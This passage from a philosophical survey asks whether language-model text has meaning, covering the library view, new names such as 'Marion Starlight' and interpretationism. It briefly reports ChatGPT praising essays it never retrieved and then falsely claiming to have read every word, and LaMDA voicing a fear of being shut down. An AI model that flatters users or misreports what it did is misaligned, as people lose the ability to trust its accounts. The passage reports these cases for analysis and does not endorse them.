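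On this view, having meaning is a low standard that even a bad reply can meet. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays. ChatGPT called one of them "a stunning piece" without having retrieved it, and when she became suspicious it claimed to have read every word. Those sentences were false and inappropriate because they had their ordinary meaning. Stone and Stojnić therefore allow that a chatbot's replies can be appropriate or inappropriate, but they leave open whether the chatbot itself means anything by them.

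### Libraries and new names

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald consider another way text could have meaning without an author's intention. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into the machine by accident, because it was copied from a page that somebody wrote. Yiu and colleagues' description of language models as a cultural technology suggests that a model's text might have meaning in the same derivative way. This account is difficult to apply to models because they write sentences nobody has written before.

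Lederman and Mahowald compare language models with two simpler programs. The first picks single words at random from a library. The words it copies are meaningful, but if it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is an accident, like a sentence formed by wind blowing sand. The second program copies a whole sentence and replaces the name in it. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the original's structure. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve a more general property they call intelligibility, which means that someone could understand the text according to the conventions of the language. Models produce intelligible text because they are trained on it, and would produce gibberish if they were trained on gibberish.

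Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a different counterfactual, in which a community's language has the same sentences as English in the same proportions but with very different meanings. A model trained there would end up with the same weights and output, so they conclude that it isn't sensitive to meaning. But this may not show that the model's output lacks meaning, since a photocopier would also make identical copies in that community, and they agree that photocopies have meaning. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, the words get their meaning from their history, which would be different in that community.

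New names are a more serious problem for the library view. Lederman and Mahowald describe asking GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for him and give some facts about his life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training data had used it for him. In an even clearer case, a model draws a new picture with typed characters and names its parts. Those parts didn't exist before, so no earlier text can have referred to them.

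Somebody else's intentions might give the new name its reference. They could be those of the raters who gave the model feedback, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without such training could do the task too. The developers might intend the model's words to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures, but a team who only wanted to measure how probable sentences are could have built the same model. The user may have intended the name to refer to whoever fits the description, but a random process could have produced the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader the most promising source. Yet a frog that evolved to croak something like "rain" before wet nights wouldn't be speaking English, even if an English speaker could learn about the weather from it.

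They therefore take seriously the possibility that models have intentions of their own. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour accurately, over a wide range of cases and without too much calculation. Consciousness isn't required, and spiders may qualify. ELIZA doesn't, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better. If a language model qualifies, it can name things in the way people do. Block's lookup table is awkward for this view, because beliefs and intentions would explain its behaviour just as easily, yet Block is sure it has none. An interpretationist could answer that the table can't exist, or could accept that it would have beliefs.

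Stone and Stojnić think that new names need no intentions either. Suppose a friend plays the same game and writes the same description, but is muddled about French history and has Paul Barras in mind. They judge that her text is still about Robespierre, because the description fits him. Their verdict is plausible for this example, where the description largely determines whom the text is about, but less so for a name introduced with hardly any description. Lederman and Mahowald also mention the option of treating most of a model's text as meaningful while denying that its new names refer. None of these answers makes the text about Marion Starlight a worse response to a user who wanted a disguised Robespierre.

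### Patterns without a speaker

Durt and colleagues are more interested in why machine text makes sense to people at all than in whether its sentences refer. They explain this by the many phrases and sequences that speakers of human languages reuse. They compare speaking to putting a hand into a glove shaped by earlier hands, which both limits and helps the hand's movement. A language model has learned the glove's movements from a vast record of them, so it can move the glove with no hand inside. The text it produces combines familiar pieces in ways that may be quite new.

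Durt and colleagues deny that the model understands anything, but not that its replies make sense to readers. Their account helps explain some of the failures. Google's LaMDA generated a reply describing a very deep fear of being shut down, and an engineer concluded that it was sentient. Durt and colleagues point out that a computer's fear of being switched off has been a cliché since *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The reply suited many conversations in fiction. They add that people also repeat clichés without thinking, which makes the machine's clichés harder to spot.

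None of these philosophers denies that a system without intentions can produce replies that people would accept. Bender and Koller come closest, but their thought experiment supports only a prediction about an octopus that has read very little text. Some replies, however, are acceptable only if somebody means them. Mallory cites Bernard Williams's view that a speaker can be sincere only if he could have chosen to be insincere. Whether or not that holds for every assertion, it matters a lot for apologies, promises and condolences. A visitor who reaches the station doesn't care whether anyone meant the directions, but a man whose father has died may be glad of a colleague's well-judged letter and then feel cheated when he learns that she never saw it. Even if the letter is better than any she would have written, he may feel cheated because he had accepted the words as hers.
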